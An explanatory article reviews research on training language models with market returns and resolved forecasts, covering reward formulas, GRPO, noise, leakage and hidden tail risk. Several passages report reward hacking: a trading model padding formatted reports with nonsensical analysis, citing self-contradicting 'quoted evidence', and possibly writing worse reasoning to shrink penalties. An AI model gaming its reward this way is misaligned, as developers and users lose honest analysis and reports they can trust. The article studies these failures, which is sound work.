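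*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, the two-decade re-evaluation that Gencay cites. FINSABER uses rolling windows of historical data to compare trading rules and reinforcement-learning traders with LLM strategies that read news and company filings. In one set of four results, the LLM agent FinMem's returns ranged from a gain of 34.6% to a loss of 48.4%.

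Much of that history predates the models' training cutoffs, so memory should have helped the LLM strategies. Their reported advantages still shrank, which suggests that a narrow choice of stocks and dates explains more of the original results than memory does. The finding of weak long-run performance is also more convincing, because any help from memory would have inflated the strategies' results.

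A more informative comparison has two similar models trade the same months under identical rules, one with a training cutoff before those months and one with a cutoff after them. If the second model does better, and its lead disappears in months that neither model's training data covers, memory becomes the more likely explanation. This isn't certain, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in more than its cutoff.

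## Training a model on market returns

Developers can also train a model on market results. They calculate an outcome reward from what happened after each decision, such as the return on a recommended stock, and adjust the model's weights to make highly rewarded decisions more likely.

### From returns to rewards

Sun and colleagues use the return almost directly. Their system, Trade-R1, reads a day of Chinese market news and recommends stocks, and its basic reward is:

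r = sum of weight × (stock's ten-day return − index's ten-day return) − 0.3%

The reward is the return on the chosen stocks minus the index's return and 0.3% for the cost of buying and selling. Subtracting the index's return doesn't fully remove market exposure. If the index rises 4%, stocks with a beta of 1.5 tend to rise about 6%, so a model that picks them earns a reward of about 1.7% without any skill.

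Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, a separate project despite the similar name, turn returns into labels. They smooth a stock's price, calculate its returns (R) over 3, 7 and 15 days, and divide each by its recent volatility (σ):

signal = 0.3 × R₃/σ₃ + 0.5 × R₇/σ₇ + 0.2 × R₁₅/σ₁₅

The top 15% of a stock's signals are labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the last 3% "strong sell". The reward depends on how closely the model's answer matches the label.

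| Model's answer | Label: strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With these values, a model that always answered "buy" would have an average reward of −0.06, while one that always answered "sell" would get −0.92. A model that can't forecast therefore learns to lean towards buying. Xiao and colleagues chose this skew because the share prices of large US companies have tended to rise.

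The paper's description also conflicts with its formulas in two places. It describes a larger penalty for wrong "buy" answers than for wrong "sell" answers, but the printed table penalises wrong "sell" answers more. More seriously, it describes returns after the decision, while the printed algorithm appears to calculate returns before it. If the training code does the same, the model was rewarded for recognising a trend that its input already showed.

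Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaQuanter*, train a model to look up prices, accounts and news before it answers "buy", "sell" or "hold". They average the stock's returns over the following week:

r = sum over h = 1 to 7 of ωₕ × (pₜ₊ₕ₊₁ / pₜ₊₁ − 1)

Here p is the closing price, t is the day of the decision, and the weights ωₕ add up to 1 and shrink for later days. The reward depends on whether r passes a threshold of 1.5%.

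| Weighted return | Buy | Sell | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5% | +1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Between −1.5% and 1.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Below −1.5% | −1 | +1 | −0.75 |

The full reward is five times this number, plus smaller scores for the length of the reasoning and the use of the lookup tools.

The threshold strongly affects what a model without skill will learn. Suppose the return is above the threshold on 30% of days, below it on 20% and in between on 50%. Always holding earns 0.13 on average and always buying earns −0.15. With a lower threshold, the shares might be 45% above, 35% below and 20% in between. Always holding then earns −0.40 and always buying earns zero. Deng and colleagues found that a badly chosen threshold made the model settle on a single action during training.

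Another system, Alpha-R1, is trained with backtest results as its reward, so any error in the simulated market becomes part of the training signal. If the simulator fills orders at prices from before the news, the model gets a higher reward by exploiting that error.

### One day of training

Trade-R1, Trading-R1 and AlphaQuanter all use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of different answers, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

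advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm then makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Xiao and colleagues also limit the size of each change and penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point.

Trade-R1 samples eight answers per prompt. The table shows a hypothetical day on which each answer recommends one stock.

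| Answers | Ten-day return relative to the index | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One picks a drug maker that then receives a surprise takeover offer | +8% | +2.33 |
| Two pick banks | +2% | +0.33 |
| Three pick utilities | 0% | −0.33 |
| Two pick a carmaker whose factory then burns down | −2% | −1.00 |

The average is 1% and the standard deviation is 3%, so the drug maker's advantage is (8 − 1) / 3, or 2.33. Nobody could have foreseen the takeover from that morning's news, but the algorithm still reinforces the whole answer, including any invented sales figure in its reasoning. It also makes the carmaker answers less likely, even if they contained the best analysis of the eight.

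Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the returns. If every return in the table were a tenth as large, the advantages would be the same. A two-week period in which the best return led by a fraction of a percent can therefore change the model as much as one with a much larger lead.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing answers within a group removes the market trend and leaves stock selection. The comparison does remove anything that affects all eight answers equally. But if the market rises and one answer picks high-beta stocks, that answer still gets a higher advantage than the others.

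### How much noise a training year contains

Suppose a model's picks beat the index by 0.2% over ten days on average, and individual results have a standard deviation of 6%. That edge would add up to about 5% a year, which most fund managers would envy. After n independent outcomes, its t-statistic is:

t = 0.2 / (6 / √n)

Reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes 3,600 outcomes. A year has only about 25 non-overlapping ten-day windows, so collecting that many outcomes at one pick per window would take 144 years.

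Trade-R1's training year has roughly 240 trading days. Sun and colleagues combined each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as dividend investing or looking for takeover targets, to produce about 3,600 prompts and nearly 29,000 answers. These answers provide fewer independent bets than their number suggests, because every answer from the same day faces the same market and windows that start on neighbouring days share most of their returns. If the results within a window had an average correlation of only 0.1, no number of answers could provide more than ten independent bets per window. That would be at most 250 a year, so collecting 3,600 would take about 14 years.

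Trading-R1's training set has about 100,000 examples drawn from 14 US stocks and funds over 354 trading days. Xiao and colleagues made about 20 examples for each stock or fund on each day by varying which data the prompt included and in what order. This variation helps the model handle missing information, but it adds no new market outcomes because all the examples for the same asset and day have the same label.

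Sampling more answers gives a better estimate of which answer would have earned the most on that day, but no information about which would have earned the most without the takeover offer.

A model can still learn from noisy rewards if it trains on enough independent days, because random errors push it in different directions on different days and mostly cancel. With one year of data, training repeats the same few chance events, and the model can learn them as if they were patterns.

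### Checking the reasoning as well as the return

Sun and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having a second model check each answer's reasoning. The news for one day runs to about 30,000 tokens, which is slow and expensive to check in full, so the check has two stages:

1. **Evidence.** Software finds every passage that mentions a recommended stock and keeps those closest in meaning to the model's answer.
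2. **Scores.** An LLM judge rates three things: whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence.

The consistency score, s, is the average of the three ratings and lies between 0 and 1. Choosing passages that resemble the answer could make the check too lenient, because a warning elsewhere in the news might never reach the judge.

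Sun and colleagues combine s with the return in two ways. The fixed reward adds them:

reward = r + 2s

The dynamic reward multiplies them:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise

The table applies both to four invented answers, with returns in percent.

| Answer | Return only | Fixed reward | Dynamic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky pick, poor reasoning (s = 0.2) | 8.0 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
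| Gain, good reasoning (s = 0.9) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Loss, good reasoning (s = 0.9) | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Loss, poor reasoning (s = 0.2) | −2.0 | −1.6 | −3.6 |

Both rewards separate the two losing answers, which a return-only reward treats as equal. But the lucky pick still ranks highest under all three rewards. With the dynamic reward, even an answer with a consistency score of 0 gets a higher reward than a perfectly reasoned one if its return is more than three times as high.

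Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that the dynamic reward reduces noise. When a poorly reasoned answer makes money by luck, its score s is close to 0, the reward halves, and the variance from noise falls by 75%. This is correct for that case, but if a lucky answer is well argued, its reward is 1.5 times the return, which more than doubles the variance. When a poorly reasoned answer loses money, the reward is twice the return and the variance is four times as high. GRPO's normalization can also undo the reduction. If all eight answers make money and have a score of 0, every reward halves and the advantages don't change.

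The dynamic reward also favours volatile stocks when the reasoning scores well. If a perfectly reasoned answer picks a stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 6%, the reward is 1.5 × 6 = 9 for a gain and −6 for a loss, an average of 1.5. For a stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 2%, the average is only 0.5, though both stocks have an expected return of zero. The reward favours the riskier stock whenever the reasoning score s is above 0.75, and Trade-R1's average score after training was 0.97.

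### Trade-R1's results

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested it on Chinese and US stocks over the next four months. The figures for the trained models are averages over five random seeds.

| | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Consistency, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
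| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | – | – | 10.4% | – |
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed reward | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Dynamic reward | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

The clearest finding is that training on returns alone damages the model. Consistency fell on Chinese stocks and the hallucination rate rose more than tenfold. Consistency also fell on US stocks. The consistency score was never part of this model's reward, so training did not favor outputs that would please or mislead the judge.

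The evidence that the check repairs the reasoning is weaker, because the consistency score is both the reward and the measure of success. A model can learn to write in a way that the judge scores highly without reasoning any better. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead the model to find ways around the check. On US stocks, which the model hadn't trained on, consistency was almost exactly the same after training with the dynamic reward as before.

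The results also raise doubts about what the score measures. On Chinese stocks, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.90, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored only 0.54. Larger models may use correct background knowledge that the selected passages don't contain, which the judge then marks as unsupported. Ratings by people who don't know which model wrote which answer would help settle this.

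The returns provide little evidence that training improved stock picking. All the models beat the Chinese index, but the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of them. The figures imply that the trained models' returns were roughly twice as volatile as the index's. An investor who borrowed to hold about twice as much of the index could have earned a similar return, before interest, at no more risk. The trained models also had drawdowns of 11% to 12%, compared with 10% for the untrained model and 4% for the index.

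On US stocks, the untrained model did better than every trained version, as did three larger models without this training, which returned between 18.4% and 21.3%. Sun and colleagues emphasize that the dynamic reward generalized better than training on returns alone, with a US return of 15.3% against 12.6%. But variation between seeds alone gives that difference a standard error of about 2 points. All five seeds also traded through the same four months. Sun and colleagues kept the test short to avoid months that the model might remember.

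The choice of check also had a large effect. When the judge read the full news instead of selected passages, the trained model returned 26.5% on Chinese stocks, less than it had before training. A developer who uses this method therefore has to test the judge as carefully as the trading model.

### Results from Trading-R1 and AlphaQuanter

Over three months in 2024, Trading-R1 returned an average of 5.0% on five large US stocks and an S&P 500 fund. GPT-4.1 returned 3.2%, and an untrained model of Trading-R1's size lost 1.1%. Xiao and colleagues don't compare these results with holding the same assets.

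The test period ran from June to August 2024. Xiao and colleagues removed those months from the training data, but the rest of the data continued until May 2025. The model therefore trained on nine months of news and company accounts from after the test period, which makes the result weak evidence of forecasting skill.

AlphaQuanter has a cleaner design. Deng and colleagues trained it on five large technology-related stocks up to March 2024 and tested it from January to June 2025. Its larger, 7-billion-parameter version had an average annualized return of 34.9%, compared with 4.5% for the same model without this training and 12.9% for buy-and-hold.

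About two thirds of AlphaQuanter's lead over buy-and-hold came from Tesla, where it gained 42.7% while the stock lost 28.9%, both annualized. Its average Sharpe ratio was 0.65, against 0.57 for buy-and-hold, a negligible difference over six months. Deng and colleagues also averaged results over many three-month windows and found a similar lead, but all the windows fell within the same six months.

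The result also depends heavily on the reward threshold. When Deng and colleagues changed it from 1.5% to 1% or 2%, the annualized return fell to between 20% and 21%, which is still above buy-and-hold. However, a real ability to forecast these stocks should probably depend less on the threshold the developer chooses to separate a sideways market from a rising one.

### Reward hacking or fitted noise

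Sun and colleagues describe the failure of return-only training as reward hacking. The model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the developer's purpose, because the reward leaves out something the developer wants. Fitting noise is a different failure, in which the model learns chance patterns in the training data that don't recur.

Testing a model on new data can help distinguish reward hacking from fitting noise. A model that hacks its reward keeps earning it on new data, while the quality the developer wanted stays low. If the model has only fitted noise, its reward drops.

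An earlier version of Trading-R1 is a clear case of reward hacking. Xiao and colleagues rewarded it for well-organized reports with the right number of sections and bullet points. It learned to write short, repetitive text and fill sections with padding. Some reports were perfectly formatted, but their analysis was nonsensical or missing. In response, Xiao and colleagues loosened the format rules and trained the model in stages, first on structure, then on evidence and finally on the trading decision.

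The revised reward gives credit for evidence if a bullet point contains a quotation and a source, but its formula doesn't check whether the quotation is real or true. In a sample report on Microsoft, the model writes that the stock's 50-day average price has risen above its 200-day average, and presents this as quoted evidence with a source. Yet the same sentence gives the 50-day average as $388.54 and the 200-day average as $411.72.

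Trade-R1's return-only model is a less clear example of hacking. Sun and colleagues believe that it memorized stocks that had done well in the training year and invented reasons for buying them. Memorizing past winners would be closer to fitting noise, or to betting that a trend will continue, than to hacking. Memorization could explain why the model did worse on US stocks, though a model that had learned something real about Chinese companies might do worse on them too. A direct test would be to remove or swap the news and see whether the model still recommends the same stocks.

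The fall in consistency could also have happened without reward hacking. Training didn't reward sound explanations, so they could get worse without increasing the model's returns. It would be hacking if the worse explanations had increased returns, but the results don't show that they did.

Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, r × s, in which a lower consistency score (s) makes the penalty smaller when r is negative. The model trained with it averaged a consistency score of 0.71 on profitable answers and 0.58 on losing ones, which they interpret as penalty evasion. But the outcome of a pick is still unknown when the model writes the answer. The model may have learned to write worse explanations when the market looks weak, or well-supported picks may lose less often.

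Training on outcomes doesn't always make the reasoning worse. Deng and colleagues had three raters score 50 decisions by AlphaQuanter from 0 to 2. Support for its main claims averaged 1.28, compared with 1.18 without the training, and the match between its plans and the information it looked up rose from 1.38 to 1.70. These ratings are more convincing than Trade-R1's consistency score because they weren't part of the reward. Support improved only slightly, though, and many claims still lacked it. In one published example, AlphaQuanter's output described an indicator of Microsoft's momentum as drifting lower, although the figures it had just retrieved rose from 72 to 77.

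### Agents that learn by keeping notes

An agent can also learn from profits and losses without changes to its weights. FinMem stores market events and its reflections in a layered memory, and adds the most relevant ones to later prompts. FinCon's agents revise written investment beliefs after comparing the results of different trading episodes.

Notes are as exposed to luck as weights are, and a single note can change the next trade. Suppose an agent uses a good rule that wins 55% of the time and writes a lesson after every trade. On average, 45 of every 100 lessons will be against the rule. If the agent waits for three losses in a row before writing a lesson, three independent trades will still all lose about 9% of the time. This will happen more often with trades that overlap in time, because they tend to lose together. But a developer can read a false lesson and delete it, which is much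 harder when the lesson is stored in a model's weights.

Deng and colleagues ran FinMem with GPT-4o on their five stocks. Its annualized return averaged 13.7%, barely above the 12.9% from buy-and-hold, but its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.30 against 0.57. Its return on each stock was within 8 percentage points of buy-and-hold, so it may have spent most of the period holding the stocks.

That comparison gives no sign that memory helped, but it doesn't show that false lessons did harm, because Deng and colleagues didn't run FinMem without its memory. A better test would run the same agent three times over the same months, once with its real notes, once with no notes, and once with the profits and losses in its notes shuffled. If the agent did no better with the real notes than with the shuffled ones, it would have learned nothing useful from its results.

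## Training a model on resolved forecasts

A trading reward depends not only on the quality of the forecast but also on how far the price moved, how much the model staked and what the trade cost. Developers can avoid much of the influence of these other factors by having the model state the probability of a dated event, such as a stock closing above $52.00 on 30 June, and rewarding it once the outcome is known. Questions can also cover elections, sport or court rulings, so a developer can collect thousands of outcomes that don't all move with the stock market.

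### Why an honest probability scores best

The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q = p. The second is noise from the event itself, which is the same for every forecast. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The table shows an event with a true probability of 60%.

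| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each reward is still noisy. The event happens 60% of the time, and when it does, the worst forecast in the table gets the best score. The 60% forecast's average lead over the 50% forecast would reach a t-statistic of 2 only after about 380 independent questions like this one.

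Rewarding profit creates a different problem because it teaches a model which side of a trade to take, but not how confident to be. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. If a model estimates the probability as p, buying s contracts at a price of m has an expected profit of s × (p − m), which grows in proportion to s. A model that estimates 52% when the price is 50 cents therefore maximises its expected reward by buying as many contracts as the rules allow, and it would do the same if its estimate were 90%.

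The Brier score can also be written as a bet. The amount by which a forecast beats the price's own Brier score is:

(m − y)² − (q − y)² = 2(q − m) × (y − (q + m)/2)

This is the profit from buying 2(q − m) contracts at a price halfway between m and q. A more extreme forecast means buying more contracts but paying more for each one, and the expected profit is highest when q = p.

### How the training algorithm can undo this

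GRPO, the algorithm behind the trading models in the previous section, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose a model gives two answers, 90% and 100%, to a question whose true probability is 90%. The 100% answer scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it scores worse on average. But with only two answers in the group, the division gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their scores. The 100% answer scores better nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards overconfident forecasts.

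Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found this pattern in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for such text and also tried another algorithm, ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't do this division either.

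### A model trained on Polymarket questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and on software-generated questions. They report 90,000 generated questions in their conclusion but 100,000 in their description of the method. Each Polymarket question came with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. They presented the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because repeating them led the model to memorise the outcomes.

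The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
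| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly helped, and the model did significantly better than o1, which is probably much larger. But it was still well behind the market price.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting one contract on every question, adding one cent to each price for costs. The trained model made $52 on $433 of purchases, which they report as a return of about 10%, though the figures give 12%. It could make money despite a worse Brier score than the market's because all its bets were the same size. When the model wrongly disagreed with the market price, a large disagreement hurt its Brier score far more than a small one, but either could lose at most the cost of one contract.

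If the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total profit by about $14, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the $52 profit. A bigger concern is that the recorded prices may have been easy to beat, perhaps because some were out of date in quiet markets. That could explain why all the models, including the untrained one, made money even when they had to bet on every question. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents.

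*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a stricter simulation, found no such profit. It tested four general-purpose models on Polymarket and Kalshi questions, accounting for recorded gaps between buying and selling prices and for Kalshi's fees. The models bet $1 whenever their forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points. All four lost money if they sold at the next update two days later, and they still lost money, though less, if they held the contracts until the outcome. These models had no special training on forecasts, so the result doesn't directly contradict that of Turtel and colleagues.

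### Training on events as they happen

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on questions about future events. Each evening, their system collected about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and kept 500, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. A day later, the system looked up the outcomes and used the negative Brier score to update the models. It discarded the roughly 36% of questions whose outcomes it couldn't find, leaving about 2,600 over the eight days of training.

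Han and colleagues then tested each model's daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. This is good evidence that delayed outcomes can train a model, but it's less clear what the models learned. Many questions followed templates, so a model could improve by learning how often each type of question resolves to "yes". The models could also visit prediction markets, so they may have become better at finding and copying the market's price.

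Both studies based the reward on outcomes, but only the models in FutureWorld learned what to search for. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model also searched during training. Its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, while accuracy rose and calibration error fell by 31%.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) applies outcome training to stock returns. Its 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 on the study's own scale, compared with 52.4 for the best commercial model. The test began 16 months after the last training outcome, so the training and test returns do not overlap. However, each score is an average of three evaluations on the same tasks. Repeating the evaluations measures how much the model's answers vary, but does not test whether its lead would hold in another market period.

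### Using the market price as the label

Developers can reduce the noise by rewarding the model for matching a market price instead of the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die roll to explain the appeal. The correct forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but the outcome is always 0 or 1, so that forecast never gets the maximum reward.

Levy measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model's answers were scored against the right answers. For a second model, each right answer was randomly replaced with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases. After 512 problems, the first model was correct about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, reached 67.5%, so the second model had learned nothing measurable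 from the 512 random outcomes.

Levy then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest questions. After training, their average scores for agreement with the price were between −0.42 and −0.31 (higher is better), compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But only the small models had trained on prices, and a model can agree with the price without predicting the outcome correctly. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reported that eight of the study's 1,024 news summaries contained the price or a figure close to it, which is too few to explain the small models' lead.

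When Levy trained models on real outcomes, they learned to answer 50% to every question. This is weak evidence against outcome training in general, because Levy used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, a choice Levy now regrets, and because Turtel and colleagues got better results with far more questions.

Outcome labels are noisy, and price labels can be biased. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and a price of 55 cents. The outcome differs from the true probability by 40 or 60 points, but these errors average out over many questions. The price is off by only 5 points, but if the market misprices similar questions in the same way, more training teaches the model that error.

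A model that has learned to match the market price perfectly has no edge over it. In the betting form of the Brier score, the difference between the model's forecast and the price, q − m, is zero, so the model has no reason to trade, and any trade would lose its transaction costs. Such a model could still be useful for questions that have no market, or as a starting point for training on outcomes.

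### Leaks and shortcuts in forecasting questions

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways these questions can reveal their answers.

Search engines are the most obvious way for outcomes to leak, because a preview of a football match may later include the final score but keep its original date. Tao and colleagues measured this by saving search results while questions were open, then repeating the searches after the outcome with a filter for older pages. Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast 60 questions with each set of results.

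| Search results | Questions whose outcome the results gave away | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the outcome (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated with a date filter, Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated with a date filter, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated with a date filter, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% that the LLM flagged as leaks were false alarms or facts that were already public. Without the saved results, a researcher could have mistaken a score of 0.080 for extraordinary skill.

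Turtel and colleagues also used Exa's date filter. They collected only headlines, which reveal less than whole pages, and had another model remove questions with leaked news, but they describe this check only for the test set. A leak in the training set would reward the model for repeating the answer and writing an argument that seems to predict it. The reasoning could look excellent, because almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent explanation may not reflect how a model reached its forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses the alternative of scoring the research process against written criteria, much like the reasoning check in Trade-R1.

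Choosing only resolved questions can leak the answer even without a search engine. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question, the answer must be "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of problem. Turtel and colleagues avoided it in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

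Questions written after the event have another bias, because news stories mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question that nobody would have asked beforehand, about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

When questions are correlated, a model can top a ranking by gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that could go either way. A model that answers 50% to each scores 0.25, while one that assumes a particular winner scores either 0 or 1. If many models enter and some gamble, a lucky gambler will probably rank first. Correlation also limits training, because those 100 questions contain only one independent outcome. Tao and colleagues reduce these problems by allowing at most one question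 per event.

Even without leaks, Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A forecaster who always gives the correct probability scores about 0.05 on events with a 5% chance of happening and 0.25 on coin flips. The score of 0.190 for Turtel and colleagues' model therefore can't be ranked against scores in *ForecastGym*.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

Tests on open questions avoid most of these leaks. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular tournament in which a team of the ten best AI systems (bots) competes against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

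| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval from about −6.5 to +6, so either side could still be moderately ahead. The best bots have clearly improved since 2025, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

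ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions, provides similar but less direct evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared recent AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and found no statistically significant differences. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the two groups did not answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

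Market prices remain harder to beat, and they matter more to a trader. ForecastBench gives models the current price for its market questions, so a model could match the price by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026 had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

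In *ForecastGym*, the models did not see the market price. Their final Brier scores on 144 questions ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market. The market's lead was close to zero on standard sports bets and came almost entirely from other questions, such as those on album sales and awards. An LLM that knew the outcomes attributed far more of the largest gaps to public information the models had not seen than to misreading. Better search might therefore help, but on these questions even a blend of model forecasts and prices, weighted towards the prices, did worse than the prices alone.

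## Hidden risk and misconduct that a profit score does not record

A trading system can earn a high profit score by taking a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss, or by breaking a rule that the score ignores. For years, its returns can look the same as those of a skilled and honest trader.

### A perfect record without skill

Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 90 cents that pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is exactly 90%. A system puts all its money into such a contract once a year. Nine times out of ten it gains 11.1%, and otherwise it loses everything. The expected profit is zero, because 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. But the system has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of winning five years in a row, which would give it a perfect record and a total gain of 69%. A developer who ran 100 of these systems on unrelated events could expect about 59 perfect records after five years.

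Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe a hedge fund that makes the same bet. Its manager, Oz, raises $100 million and sells options that pay out $111 million if an event with a 10% probability happens within the year. He collects about $11 million for the options and puts all the money in Treasury bills that pay 4%. The fund makes 15.5% before fees in a year without the event, but investors are left with about $4.5 million if it happens. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the profit above the Treasury-bill return, and can expect to earn more than $19 million over five years.

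Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can imitate any record of beating a benchmark in this way. To multiply the benchmark's return by x in one year, the manager sells options that cost 1 − 1/x for each dollar they might pay out. The proceeds increase the fund's holdings x-fold, and the options expire worthless with a probability of at least 1/x. Over several years:

chance of completing the record ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

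An unskilled manager therefore has at least a 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, chance of matching someone who beats the benchmark by 10% a year for ten years, without knowing how that person makes money. The proof assumes that options trade at fair prices and that trading is free, so real costs would lower these odds somewhat.

Few managers would do anything as blatant as Oz, but Foster and Young cite research by Agarwal and Naik, who found that the returns of many hedge funds resemble those from selling insurance against a fall in the stock market. This doesn't show that the managers meant to deceive anyone, and a program that learns from profits could also arrive at such a strategy without any intent to deceive.

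### What a short reward window misses

Trade-R1's training reward covers ten trading days, and a year has about 25 such windows. If a strategy has a 10% chance of losing everything in a year, and that risk is spread evenly, the chance of the loss in any one window is about 0.42%. If the risk is fairly priced, the strategy gains about 0.42% in each window without the loss. One year of training data has a 90% chance of containing no such loss, in which case training reinforces the strategy as if its gains carried no risk. Ten years of data would still have a 35% chance of containing none.

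A reward based on the Sharpe ratio makes this worse, because steady gains have almost no volatility until the loss arrives.

Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, it can also hide the size of a loss. If seven of eight answers have equal rewards and the eighth does worse, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, whether it trails the others by 1% or loses the whole account.

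### Longer deadlines and penalties

The obvious remedy is to pay the manager differently, and Foster and Young examine four ways of doing so:

- **High-water marks.** The manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This has no effect on Oz, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.
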